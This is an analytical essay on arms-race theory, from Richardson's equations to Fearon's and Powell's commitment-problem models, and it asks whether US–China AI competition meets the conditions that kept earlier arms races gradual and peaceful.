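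Stevenson gives only "mixed endorsement" to the claim that arms races over numbers, rather than technology, are the most dangerous. Of the three land races he studies, the 1866–70 race was the most technological and the 1910–14 race the least, and both ended in war. The 1887–93 race fell between them and ended peacefully. (The online manuscript of his chapter in one place calls the pre-1914 race "qualitative", but the printed text, edited by Mahnken and colleagues, has "quantitative".) Britain's long naval race with France and Russia is further evidence against the claim.

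There is better evidence that the opening phase of a race is dangerous. Both wars broke out about four years after a race began suddenly. The race of 1887–93 grew more gradually out of older tensions, and Moltke called for war in its first year. But a long race is not necessarily safe, since Argentina and Chile were still close to fighting in the last months of their twelve-year race.

Stevenson suggests that an arms race is most destabilizing near the point where one side overtakes the other. He thinks Germany's leaders went to war in 1870 and 1914 to forestall such a shift. According to History News Network, Hitler decided to attack Poland once he saw that he was losing the arms race, which fits the same pattern. But Stevenson also points to the early 1960s, when the United States surged ahead of the Soviet Union and no war followed.

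His finding comes from three land races, all involving Prussia or Germany. One of them ended peacefully even though German generals feared a crossover. In the naval cases, France overtook Britain in ironclads and Argentina overtook Chile, but neither Britain nor Chile attacked. Britain had the industry to win back its lead within a few years, and Chile could order larger ships from abroad. In spring 1914 German leaders were also still considering peaceful ways to preserve their advantage, but further rounds of spending would have been politically harder to finance for Germany than for its rivals.

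## What keeps an arms competition gradual and predictable?

An arms competition stays gradual if each side answers the other's increases with smaller ones and neither can gain a winning lead in a single step. It is easier to predict if the rivals can see what the other is building and have time to respond. Even a gradual, predictable competition may end in war, because a government can decide to attack at any level of arms.

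### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, who counted the wars that historians linked to arms races, was a Quaker physicist. He began to describe the causes of war in equations while serving in the Friends Ambulance Unit during the First World War. As Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, points out, Richardson cited Grey, and his equations express a similar view of how two frightened states drive each other on:

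dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the arms of the two countries and t is time, so dx/dt is the speed at which the first country's arms grow. It depends on three terms:

- **ky** is the reaction to the rival's arms. A nervous country has a high k.
- **−ax** is "fatigue", the drag that a country's own arms place on further growth, for example through their cost.
- **g** is "grievance", a constant push that would make the country arm even if neither side had any weapons.

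The second equation works the same way, with l, b and h in place of k, a and g.

Arms stop changing when both rates of growth are zero. Solving the equations for that point gives:

x = (bg + kh) / (ab − kl)

y = (ah + lg) / (ab − kl)

If all the constants are positive, the race settles at these levels when the product of the two fatigue terms, ab, is greater than the product of the two reaction terms, kl. If ab is smaller than kl, the formula gives negative levels, which the countries can never reach, and both sides' arms grow without limit.

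The table shows three races between identical countries, starting from no arms, with time in years. In all three, k = l = 1 and g = h = 1, so only fatigue (a and b) varies. With a = b = 2, each side settles at (2 + 1) / (4 − 1) = 1. With a = b = 1.1, each settles at (1.1 + 1) / (1.21 − 1) = 10. With a = b = 0.8, both sides' arms grow without limit.

| Fatigue (a = b) | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Final level |
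|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.0 | 3.9 | 6.3 | 8.6 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 8.6 | 31.9 | 268 | None |

After one year, the race that will settle at 10 looks almost the same as the race that will never settle, so a slow start is poor evidence that a race will stay slow.

Doubling the grievance terms, g and h, doubles the final level of arms but, unlike a change in fatigue, does not affect whether the race settles. In this model, a diplomatic agreement that reduces grievances therefore lowers the level of arms in a stable race, but it can stop a runaway race only if it turns grievance into goodwill while arms are still low.

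Adding a third country can also destabilize a race. Smith notes that three countries can be unstable together even when each pair is stable. For example, if a third identical country joins the race in the middle row of the table, each country reacts to two rivals instead of one. Its combined reaction of 2 exceeds its fatigue of 1.1, so the race escalates without limit instead of settling at 10.

### What the equations leave out

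Richardson tested his model on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914. Spending grew exponentially, which he took as support for the model. But pressure from arms manufacturers and officers at home might have produced the same growth. Later researchers tried to estimate his equations from spending data, and Smith reports that most surveys of this work find limited evidence of a stable relationship. India and Pakistan fitted the pattern better than most between 1962 and 1997, but the relationship seemed to break down around the time both acquired nuclear weapons.

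The constants are also hard to interpret. A high value of *a* might mean that arms are exhausting the country, as Richardson thought, or only that a slow bureaucracy is moving towards a target. Only the first reading implies an economic limit.

A larger problem is that nobody in the model makes a decision. Richardson said that the equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". His governments don't plan ahead, hide what they are building, or choose whether to fight. If two countries settle at 10 units each, the equations cannot show whether one of them would gain by attacking. A runaway race might also end in bankruptcy instead of war. Smith therefore distinguishes the stability of an arms race, which concerns the level of arms, from strategic stability.

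*Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon 2011, draft) adds the missing decisions. In each period, two identical states choose whether to add one unit of arms. Each then sees the other's choice and decides whether to attack. Arms accumulate, and an attacker wins only if it has at least m times as many as the defender, so a higher m means a stronger defence.

If the states are patient and value conquest enough, they build until neither could win by adding one more unit while the other added none. Suppose an attacker needs a 2-to-1 advantage. When each state has one unit, adding another gives a ratio of 2 to 1, which is enough. When each has two, adding another gives only 3 to 2, so both can safely stop. If an attacker needs 3 to 1, the states can stop at one unit each. If an attacker needs only 1.1 to 1, the states have to build eleven each.

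How much a state can build before its rival responds matters just as much. If a two-to-one disadvantage makes a state unsafe, and its rival could add three units before it responded, two units each would no longer be enough, because the rival would lead 5 to 2. They would need four each. Large steps, slow replies and poor intelligence all raise the number needed, because each lets a state gain more before the other can respond.

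When the required ratio in Fearon's model falls to exactly one to one, the states build weapons in every period forever, but they never fight as long as they keep pace. In a richer version, where extra weapons raise the chance of victory gradually, the states may fight at the start because arming until both are safe would cost too much. This is more likely when attack has the advantage and the states want each other's territory.

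Unequal forces make behaviour harder to predict. Suppose an attacker needs 1.5 times the defender's forces to win, and the states have 5 units and 4. If only the stronger state adds a unit, it will lead 6 to 4 and can win. If the weaker state expects this, it will build too, and the stronger state will have wasted its money. But if the stronger state therefore doesn't build, the weaker one has no need to build either, and the stronger state could again gain a winning advantage by adding a unit. Neither state has a choice that is always best, so each chooses partly at random, which creates some risk of war.

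In the simplest version of the model, such a gap is more dangerous the earlier it opens, which resembles Huntington's argument about the opening phase of a race. But when the states differ in their aims or in how fast they can build, Fearon finds perhaps some tendency for the danger to grow as the race goes on. In the main versions of the model, each state also knows the other's aims, which European governments before 1914 did not.

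Richardson's approach also fits some technologies badly. According to Smith, Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator argue that the approach implicitly assumes constant or declining returns, so that each extra weapon is worth no more than the one before. If returns increase, the leader's advantage grows, and weaker rivals have a reason to turn to other methods, such as terrorism. The competition may also be able to settle at more than one level of arms, in which case arms control could move it from a high level to a low one.

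### Offence, defence and telling them apart

Fearon's ratio m is one way to measure the offence–defence balance. Jervis divides the balance into two questions, one of which is how much a state must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. If it must spend less than a dollar, each reply is smaller than the increase that provoked it.

Suppose a state can offset each dollar of its rival's arms spending for 50 cents. If one state spends an extra $100 million, the other restores its security with $50 million. The first replies with $25 million, and total spending across all rounds approaches $200 million. If offsetting a dollar costs $1.20 instead, the replies rise to $120 million, then $144 million, and keep growing. In Richardson's model, a strong defence lowers k and l, the coefficients for how strongly each state responds to the other's arms.

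The other question is whether it is better to strike first or wait, given the forces both sides already have. The answer affects what governments do in a crisis. Unprotected missiles and many bombers make a crisis more dangerous because their owner has to use them before the enemy destroys them. Ships that are safe in harbour don't create this pressure.

Jervis's second variable is whether rivals can distinguish defensive weapons and policies from offensive ones. If they can, a peaceful state can protect itself without alarming its neighbours. It also gets a warning when another state prepares to attack, since offensive weapons usually take time to build and are hard to disguise.

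Offensive and defensive weapons are often hard to tell apart in practice. At the disarmament talks between the world wars, the Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga thought the answer depended on which end of the weapon one was looking at. Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, replied that people could still recognize the clear cases on either side of an unclear boundary. Fortifications are fairly clearly defensive, because they cannot occupy enemy territory. Most delegations agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially useful for attack. But Egypt's attack on Israel in 1973 depended on anti-aircraft weapons, which appear purely defensive.

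The two variables give four cases, which Jervis illustrated with nuclear forces.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Rivals cannot tell them apart** | The most dangerous case, in which arms races are likely and both sides want to strike first. Example: vulnerable land-based missiles with several warheads each | The security dilemma exists, but both sides can be safe with similar forces. Example: well-protected land-based missiles with one warhead each |
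| **Rivals can tell them apart** | Peaceful states can choose different weapons from aggressors, but aggression may succeed. Example: missile submarines that the enemy can find and destroy | The safest case, in which states have little reason to race or strike first. Example: missile submarines that the enemy cannot find |

Jervis lists nuclear missiles under defence even though nobody can reliably stop them. He reasons that a state will not attack if the victim can still destroy it in return, so a force that can survive an attack protects its owner much as a strong defence would.

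Putting several accurate warheads on each missile makes striking first attractive, because one missile might then destroy several. If each missile carries only one warhead, an attacker uses up more than one missile for every missile it destroys. Missile submarines weaken the arms race because one side's submarine missiles are not the main threat to the other's, so each side can decide how many it needs without counting its rival's.

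Jervis admitted that this last argument depends on what leaders believe. If they think more missiles bring political influence, or that they could fight a limited nuclear war, they may still compete in numbers.

Jervis placed Europe before 1914 closest to the most dangerous case, partly because its leaders believed that attackers had the advantage. Its technology, however, belonged in the safest case. Lieber's evidence about what German officers expected weakens this example. Jervis also concedes that his theory cannot easily explain how the powers avoided war in the earlier crises.

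The 1922 agreement that followed the Washington Naval Conference is a better example of the theory at work. Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States promised not to fortify its Pacific islands. Each navy was then strong near home and weak far away, so each country could defend itself but could not easily threaten the other. The agreement lasted only while both were willing to accept the existing order.

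The same limit applied in Europe between the wars. Britain and France expected defence to keep its advantage, so they thought it safe to arm slowly. That would have worked if Germany had been satisfied with the status quo, but Hitler wanted to change it, and his army looked for a way to break through strong defences. A defensive advantage reduces the danger that states will attack out of fear much more reliably than the danger that they will attack out of ambition.

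Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, uses a formal model and historical examples to argue that increasing the advantage of offence can sometimes lead to better outcomes. The standard view that a greater defensive advantage is better may still hold in most cases, but it is less reliable than Jervis's table suggests.

### When is arming the sensible response?

Richardson and Jervis explain how states come to race, while the political scientist Charles Glaser asks whether they should. In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* (2004), he argues that if a state's international position requires a build-up, then arming is its best policy, even if doing so provokes a war. A build-up that does not suit the state's position makes it less secure and war unnecessarily likely. Glaser calls only this second kind of race "dangerous". He studied build-ups ranging from the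 German navy before 1914 to the American nuclear arsenal, and judged nearly all of them "suboptimal".

Whether a state should arm depends on its wealth and also, according to Glaser's *Rational Theory of International Politics*, on its motives, its military capabilities and what it knows about its rival's motives. Glaser (2012) points out that distance, especially across water, can protect a state from a more powerful one, as can the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. A state with either protection may gain little from matching every increase in its rival's arms.

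The rival's motives matter because the right response depends on them, which is also why they determine whether the spiral or the deterrence model applies. *Fear Factor* (Glaser, 2024) describes deterrence as the standard response to a greedy state, one that wants more than security, but offers no such simple response to an insecure state.

Glaser's standard is a useful test of policy, but it does not show whether a race is benign in the ordinary sense. A government can make the right decision about arms by this standard and still end up in a terrible war. France and Russia had good reasons to rearm after 1911, but their rearmament gave German generals a reason to fight in 1914. The test is also easier to apply afterwards, when historians know more about each side's intentions than its rivals did.

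### Six conditions for later use

These theories and the earlier cases suggest six conditions that help keep an arms competition safe. The conditions are hypotheses, and testing them independently would require different cases.

| Condition | Support from theory | Support from cases |
|---|---|---|
| Each step is small relative to existing forces | Strong: an unanswered step then gives no winning lead | Mixed: the *Dreadnought* upset the naval balance and contributed to a scare, but not to an immediate war |
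| Build times are long enough for a reply | Strong: a state can wait for evidence before it responds | Fair: Britain regained its lead in ironclads, while Greece considered attacking because its new ships would arrive too late |
| Rivals can see and count each other's forces | Strong: secrecy increases the lead a state can gain before anyone responds | Mixed: governments published their naval programmes, but Britain still suspected secret building in 1909 |
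| Money and politics set a ceiling | Strong: this is fatigue in Richardson's equations | Good: costs helped to stop Argentina and Chile, and to slow France in the 1890s |
| A lead gives no knockout | Strong: a temporary advantage is then worth much less | Fair: German generals saw no quick victory around 1890, whereas France and Prussia both expected to win in 1870 |
| Leaders can refuse to fight | Weak: the formal models have little to say about it | Good, but from few cases: Bismarck overruled Moltke in 1887 |

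Small steps, long build times, visible forces and limited budgets mainly affect whether a race is gradual and predictable. Whether it ends in war depends more on what a side could achieve with a lead and on the people who decide how to use it.

Several of the conditions can also fail in ways the theory makes easy to overlook. Visibility lets rivals respond to each other, but it does not make them stop building. When Britain published its 1889 naval programme, its navy was already as strong as those of France and Russia combined, yet France and Russia both increased their spending. According to Military Strategy Magazine, Britain then added three battleships to its original target of ten. Visibility and long build times can even strengthen the motive for preventive war, as they did in Germany.

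A spending ceiling helps most when it restrains both sides at about the same time. Jervis expects the security dilemma to weaken when pressing needs at home make arms more costly, since the state then behaves as if it were less vulnerable. In 1914 the ceiling restrained Germany before its rivals, which made its generals more worried.

Formal theory explains the ability to refuse less well than it explains the other conditions. In Fearon's simplest model, a state attacks whenever it has enough weapons to win, so the model can't explain a refusal to attack like Bismarck's in 1887.

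A leader can more easily resist pressure to act if waiting is unlikely to be fatal. Jervis argues that a state which can survive a surprise attack doesn't have to act on the first ambiguous sign of danger. But leaders and their advisers may disagree about whether their state is that secure. When American officials debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, its opponents thought the United States had a large enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters thought catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviet Union got the bomb first.

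## When does a shift in power give a state reason to attack first?

A state has reason to attack first when it is about to lose more power in one step than its rival can compensate it for beforehand. The speed of the shift therefore matters as much as its size, and a change that is harmless over several years may lead to war if it happens all at once.

### Why rivals don't simply settle

Both sides lose something in a war, whoever wins. Two governments that can roughly foresee how a war would end should therefore be able to agree on that result in advance and avoid the fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, called their failure to do so the central puzzle about war. He argued that many familiar accounts of war, such as the lack of an authority above states to prevent it or a declining state's fear of the future, don't explain why the two sides could not find a bargain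 that both preferred.

He illustrated the puzzle with two players who can share $100 if they agree on how to split it. They can also fight, which costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, suppose state A would win a war with probability p, and the two states would lose c(A) and c(B) by fighting, measured as shares of the prize. Both then prefer peace if A's share lies between p − c(A) and p + c(B).

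One obstacle to a bargain is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and has reason to mislead the other. If both players are certain of winning, fighting looks worth $80 to each, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. Talking may not help. Before the war of 1904–05, many Russians had a low opinion of the Japanese army. Japan could not correct them, because Russia had no reason to believe Japan's boasts, and revealing its war plan would have made the plan less likely to work.

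The other main obstacle is the commitment problem, in which at least one side would have a reason to break a bargain later, even if both sides agree about their relative strength and know exactly what would satisfy the other.

### What a rising state cannot promise

A rising state does not want a war while it is still weak, so it would gladly promise to limit its demands later. But once it is stronger, it can demand more, and the declining state will have to give way because it will be less likely to win a war. Both governments can foresee this, so the declining state has little reason to trust the promise.

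In Fearon's model this happens even if neither side is especially greedy and each understands the other perfectly. The declining state attacks because "it fears the peace it will have to accept" after its rival has grown, even if it does not expect an invasion. Fearon cites the 1991 war over Kuwait as an example. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but controlling more oil would have given it considerable bargaining power over a country that depended on oil.

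He applies the same reasoning to Russia before 1914. Russian leaders might have liked to promise not to press Austria-Hungary too hard in the Balkans, because such a promise would have given Germany less reason to fight soon. But nobody could have enforced it. Once Russia was stronger, it could have expected Austria-Hungary to accept a somewhat more aggressive policy, and would have been tempted to pursue one whatever its original intentions.

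Sometimes a concession itself shifts the balance of power. In 1939 Stalin demanded tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they thought he would use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that Fearon thinks both wanted to avoid.

A rising state can sometimes solve the problem by giving up part of its new strength immediately. Under the older European practice of "compensation", a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. The rivals then had less reason to attack and did not have to rely on a promise about the future.

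### A worked example

Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* models how much a rising state would have to concede. The version here uses simple numbers. Two states divide a prize worth 1 in every period. In each period, the rising state makes an offer, and the declining state either accepts it or fights. A war settles the division permanently, but the declining state loses 0.2 in every period from then on. Both states value a benefit in the next period at 0.9 times the same benefit now.

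At that discount, a benefit of 1 in every period is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/0.1 = 10 today. The value of war to the declining state is therefore:

War value = (chance of winning − 0.2) / 0.1

This comes to 4 if its chance of winning is 0.6, 3.5 if the chance is 0.55, and 3 if it is 0.5.

The example assumes that the rising state makes all the offers, so it never concedes more than it must. From the next period onwards, the declining state can expect only as much as it could get by fighting then. To accept peace now, it needs a payment that covers the difference:

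Needed payment = war value today − 0.9 × war value tomorrow

| Change in the declining state's chance | War value today | 0.9 × war value tomorrow | Needed payment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step: 0.6 to 0.5 | 4.0 | 2.70 | 1.30 | War, because there is only 1 to give |
| Two steps, first: 0.6 to 0.55 | 4.0 | 3.15 | 0.85 | Peace |
| Two steps, second: 0.55 to 0.5 | 3.5 | 2.70 | 0.80 | Peace |
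| No further change: 0.5 to 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.70 | 0.30 | Peace |

If the declining state's chance stayed at 0.6, it would accept 0.4 in each period. If its chance falls by 0.1, it loses 0.1 in every later period, which is worth 0.9 today, so it now needs 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3. Starting from 0.6, the rising state can compensate for a fall of at most about 0.067 in one step.

With two smaller steps, the declining state receives 0.85, then 0.8, then 0.3 in every later period. Together these amounts are worth 4 today, exactly what it could get by fighting. The rising state can give this much because it spreads the compensation over two periods instead of one. The same total shift is therefore dangerous in one step but safe in two, which is the main reason to ask whether rapid AI progress could prompt an attack. A "period" in the model is best understood as the time the two states need to agree on a bargain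 and carry it out, not as a fixed length of time.

The outcome also depends on how much there is to share. If the prize shrank to 0.8 for one period, the rising state could not make the first transfer of 0.85, and even the slower shift would lead to war. Powell therefore expects more fighting in hard times. Loans or foreign aid can make war less likely. In the one-step case, an ally that supplied the missing 0.3 would prevent it.

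### How large does the shift have to be?

The threshold of 0.067 depends heavily on the assumption that the rising state makes all the offers. Powell (2006) gives a more general test in *War as a Commitment Problem*. He shows that bargaining must fail if the shift in power during one period is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is the total to be divided minus what the two sides could secure by fighting. The test allows the rising state to promise its rival everything in the future except what it could win for itself in a war.

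Suppose that war also reduces the rising state's payoff by 0.2 a period. Once the odds are even, fighting is worth 3 to the rising state, so it can credibly leave at most 7 of the 10 to the declining state. If the declining state also gets the whole of the current prize, its total is 1 + 0.9 × 7 = 7.3, far more than the 4 it could get by fighting. The fall in its chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.5 therefore need not cause war.

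By this test, war is certain only if the declining state's chance of winning drops from 0.6 to below about 0.13 in a single step. If the drop is between about 7 and 47 percentage points, the outcome depends on how the two states bargain. A declining state that can insist on good terms later has less reason to fight now.

Powell admits that a shift larger than the whole bargaining surplus may seem implausible. States can also resist a shift, for example by spending a larger share of a shrinking economy on weapons. But he points out that power can shift abruptly when a third country changes sides, a possibility his two-player models leave out.

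A large advantage in striking first can create the same problem without any long-term trend. Suppose that whoever attacks first in the $100 example wins three times out of four. Attacking is then worth 0.75 × 100 − 20 = $55 to each player, and no split of $100 gives both that much. If the attacker wins only three times out of five, attacking is worth $40, so any split that gives each player at least $40 leaves neither with a reason to attack. Powell treats this as another shift in power, because a state that chooses to negotiate gives its rival the chance to strike first.

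The motive in this case is pre-emptive, and Fearon doubts that it has often caused war by itself. He notes that even in July 1914, leaders did not argue that one side would attack no matter what they agreed to. They had lived in peace with the same weapons before the crisis. He thinks a first-strike advantage is more likely to contribute to war by leaving fewer bargains that both sides would keep.

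### What if the shift is uncertain or hidden?

The worked example assumes that both states know exactly how far power will shift. No general staff can estimate its chance of victory to within five percentage points, yet in the example an error of that size can make the difference between peace and war. A declining state can accept the rising state's offer if it expects its chance of victory to fall by 0.05, but it will attack if it wrongly expects a fall of 0.1. The elder Moltke favoured war in 1870 partly because he feared that French rearmament would erase Prussia's advantage, though France was not close to catching up.

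Uncertainty can also make war less likely. Suppose the fall from 0.6 to 0.5 has an even chance of happening. The declining state's expected war value tomorrow is then 3.5 instead of 3, and the amount it must receive to keep the peace drops from 1.3 to 0.85, which the rising state is able to give. *Peaceful Uncertainty*, a paper that replaces known shifts with estimates based on past and present capabilities, reaches a similar conclusion. Commitment problems still cause war in its model, but less often than earlier models predicted.

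Arming in secret is more dangerous than arming openly. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large, rapid shifts in power come from decisions to invest in arms, whereas the usual theory attributes them to economic growth. A government can decide not to arm if it expects that arming would provoke an attack. In their model, peace prevails when rivals can see the decision perfectly, because the threat of preventive war deters the build-up. If a state can arm in secret, it may be tempted to finish before its rival can stop it. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive proof that the state is arming.

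In the worked example, a state might attack on fairly weak suspicion. Suppose the declining state suspects its rival of secretly developing a weapon that would cut the declining state's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.3. If it puts the probability at q, its expected war value tomorrow is 4 − 3q, and it needs a payment of 4 − 0.9 × (4 − 3q) = 0.4 + 2.7q. This is more than 1 once q is above about 22 percent. A state that put the probability at one in four would therefore attack, even though it thought the rival was probably not building the weapon. The calculation leaves out anything the rival could do to prove that it was not building the weapon, such as admitting inspectors.

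Transparency did not deter arming before 1914. Russia adopted its army programme openly, despite the risk of a German attack. One possible reason is that France and Russia had become more confident of winning such a war. Another is that Germany never clearly told them which measures would lead it to fight. Visible arming prevents war through deterrence only if the rising state believes its rival's threat to attack and can stop arming in time.

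### Would an attack solve the problem?

Fearon's and Powell's models both assume that a war settles the dispute for good. In Powell's, the winner eliminates the loser. In real wars, the defeated state often survives, with the same population and a stronger reason to rearm.

Attacking is worth less if it might fail to stop the rival's rise. In the one-step fall from 0.6 to 0.5, if there is a 40 percent chance that the rival would recover and leave the declining state with a value of only 3, no better than if it had waited, the value of attacking now falls from 4 to 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 3 = 3.6. The needed payment is then 3.6 − 2.7 = 0.9, and peace is possible again. A government therefore has a weaker case for war if it expects only to delay its rival than if it expects to end the threat.

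The models also treat each state as a single decision-maker. Fearon deliberately sets aside leaders who gain from a war while others suffer for it, although he considers them very important in practice. Powell shows that if victory would help a ruling faction stay in power, the faction may choose war over a settlement that would be better for the country.

### How often have preventive motives led to war?

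The answer depends on whether one counts every war in which somebody had a preventive motive or only wars that this motive alone was enough to cause. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war, not a war of conquest". But the political scientist Jack Levy concluded that preventive motives are rarely enough to cause a war by themselves.

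Taylor's claim is too sweeping. The war of 1870 was partly preventive, but Bismarck also wanted southern Germany. The claim also leaves out the declining states that stayed at peace, just as a list of arms races that ended in war leaves out the races that didn't. *Essays on Power Shifts, Information Uncertainty and International Conflict*, a Vanderbilt University dissertation, notes that states often rise and decline and that large shifts in power do not always lead to war. Britain did not attack when France overtook it in ironclads, and Bismarck refused the preventive wars that his generals proposed.

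Fearon's own reading of 1914 is closer to Levy's. German leaders accepted a serious risk of war with Russia, but at the start of the crisis they seem to have hoped Russia would give way. He therefore doubts that the preventive motive alone caused the war. It made Germany more willing to risk war, but the war also required each side to misjudge what the other would accept.

The best statistical support Powell cites for his mechanism comes from American state politics, where parties that expected to lose control of a legislature were more likely to adopt rules that made their policies hard to reverse. He concedes that this evidence has limited relevance to conflicts outside strong institutions, because a change of a few seats can transfer a majority at once, while it is much less clear what would shift military power so quickly. He calls the importance of shifting power as a cause of conflict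 "an open question".

An arms race can also give a state reason to attack when power is not shifting. If deterring a rival requires heavy spending year after year, a government may compare that cost with the cost of one war that would remove the threat. Powell finds this reasoning in a 1953 letter from President Eisenhower to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, written before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. Eisenhower apparently thought the United States could deter an attack, but he feared that the indefinite expense would lead either to war or to some form of dictatorship. He wrote that the government would then have to consider whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war at the best moment. Chile faced a similar choice in 1901 and settled with Argentina, while the United States kept paying for deterrence.

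## Does AI competition meet the conditions that kept older races gradual?

AI competition meets only some of the conditions that kept older races gradual. Progress has been fairly regular since 2024, and money, chips and electricity still limit it. But AI changes far faster than battleships or conscript armies did, and rivals struggle to measure what the other side has. Inspectors would also find it hard to tell military AI from civilian AI.

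### Is it an arms race at all?

Most spending on AI is not an arms race in the usual sense, because companies are investing to sell services to civilians. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* points out that the leading firms are not building weapons. The Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) suggests that a few American and Chinese companies are competing for market share, and that people mistake this for a contest between nations.

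In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, applies the definition of an arms race that Wallace used in his statistical study. Wallace thought military spending normally grew by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and by more than 10 percent in an arms race. Bloomberg Government found only $5 billion of AI research and development in the Pentagon's 2020 budget, about 0.7 percent of the total. In an interview with Rodriguez in October 2025, Scharre put the share at about 1 percent and said this was "not even a priority".

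This argument shows that military AI is a small part of military spending, but it could still be growing very fast. Doubling the Pentagon's AI spending would have raised its whole budget by less than 1 percent. The 10 percent threshold is also strict. Between 1904 and 1913, German naval spending grew by about 9 percent a year and British naval spending by about 3 percent, so the best-known arms race before 1914 would fail the test if it were applied to the two navies' budgets.

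Scharre's argument about adoption is stronger. He thinks the American and Chinese armed forces will have access to roughly the same AI, so a lead of six to twelve months between laboratories means little if the US military is five or ten years behind in using what they produce. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a related argument about economic power, that countries gain more by spreading a general-purpose technology through their economies than by inventing it first. In interviews that Pruet, Makanju and colleagues conducted for OpenAI, former officials also often called adoption the decisive factor (*AI and International Security*, 2026). Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, compared an armed force that cannot absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

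Governments can try to shorten this delay, however. Lawfare reports that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has ordered the military to integrate AI into various systems, arguing that military AI will be a race and "speed wins". The Pentagon's main AI-assisted targeting system, Maven, had more than 20,000 users by May 2025. Scharre's estimate of the delay may therefore be becoming outdated.

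He prefers to call the competition a security dilemma rather than an arms race, but he thinks it could still do harm, because each side may feel forced to automate more of its forces to keep up with the other. Civilian technology can also shift military power. Europe's share of world manufacturing rose from about a quarter in 1790 to 62 percent in 1900, while China's fell from about a third to 6 percent, and European states used their new wealth to conquer.

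Ferguson (2026), who had earlier blamed Germany's limited budget for its decision to fight in 1914, takes a darker view in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*. He sees two "barely controlled" AI races, one between a handful of companies and the other between the United States and China. He compares the present to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. In the Cold War, the Soviet Union would not discuss limits on strategic weapons until it had caught up, but Ferguson thinks China has reason to negotiate now because it is behind and feels vulnerable. He wants the two countries to stop the most powerful models from spreading, as the nuclear powers tried to do with the bomb. He also wants companies to agree not to release ever more advanced models to the public.

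Ferguson's analogy works best for the fears that a temporary lead can create. It works less well for the technology, because AI, unlike an atomic bomb, can be downloaded and used to write software. In September 2026, after Ferguson wrote, the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. Neither step limits what either country may build.

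### How fast is AI changing?

A government that saw its rival order battleships had years to respond. AI models can change substantially in months. METR, an organisation that tests them, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Three years later, it was at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

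From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, but more recent estimates of the doubling time are shorter. The UK government's AI Security Institute calculated 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), using METR's data on tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives roughly four months.

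A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 11-fold in two years, while one that doubles every four months grows 64-fold. A government that planned for the slower rate and got the faster one would, after two years, face models with almost six times the time horizon it expected.

The Capabilities Index published by Epoch AI, a research group, looks less alarming. It combines the results of many tests into one score, and the best score has risen by about 14 or 15 points a year since 2024. GPT-5 had the best score in August 2025, at 150. At 15 points a year, the best score would have reached about 166 in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra scored 167.

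The two measures are compatible. Something that doubles at regular intervals grows explosively, but anyone who knows the interval can predict it. The index suggests recent progress has been regular, and METR's data suggest it has been fast. But the pace of regular progress can still change, and Epoch found that its index rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before.

An average can also hide a jump in one skill. According to Ferguson, Mythos found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also linked several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, in a way that would let an attacker take full control of a machine. A rival's armed forces may care much more about that skill than about the average. Similarly, total naval tonnage would not have shown why the *Dreadnought* was important.

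### What can rivals see?

Rivals can count many of the inputs to AI. Large data centres are hard to hide, and Epoch ranks them by the electricity they can use. Listed companies also publish their spending plans, although these change more than the German navy laws did. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put the 2026 plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $640 billion or more in January and at $720–740 billion in October.

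The abilities of the models that the data centres produce are harder to measure. METR calls its estimates above 16 hours unreliable because its current set of tasks is too easy to tell the best models apart. Results also depend on how much computing power the tester uses. Pruet and colleagues note that a model may fail a task when it reasons briefly but succeed when it has more computing power. A rival that tests a model with little computing power may therefore underestimate it.

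Scharre expects military software to be especially hard to compare. A general staff can see that its opponent has three times as many aircraft, but it may learn only by fighting whose algorithm controls a swarm of drones better. Staffs before 1914 had similar trouble judging the quality of each other's troops. But Scharre also argues that AI may help states watch each other's forces and make surprise attacks harder to prepare, and notes that the United States saw Russia's preparations to invade Ukraine.

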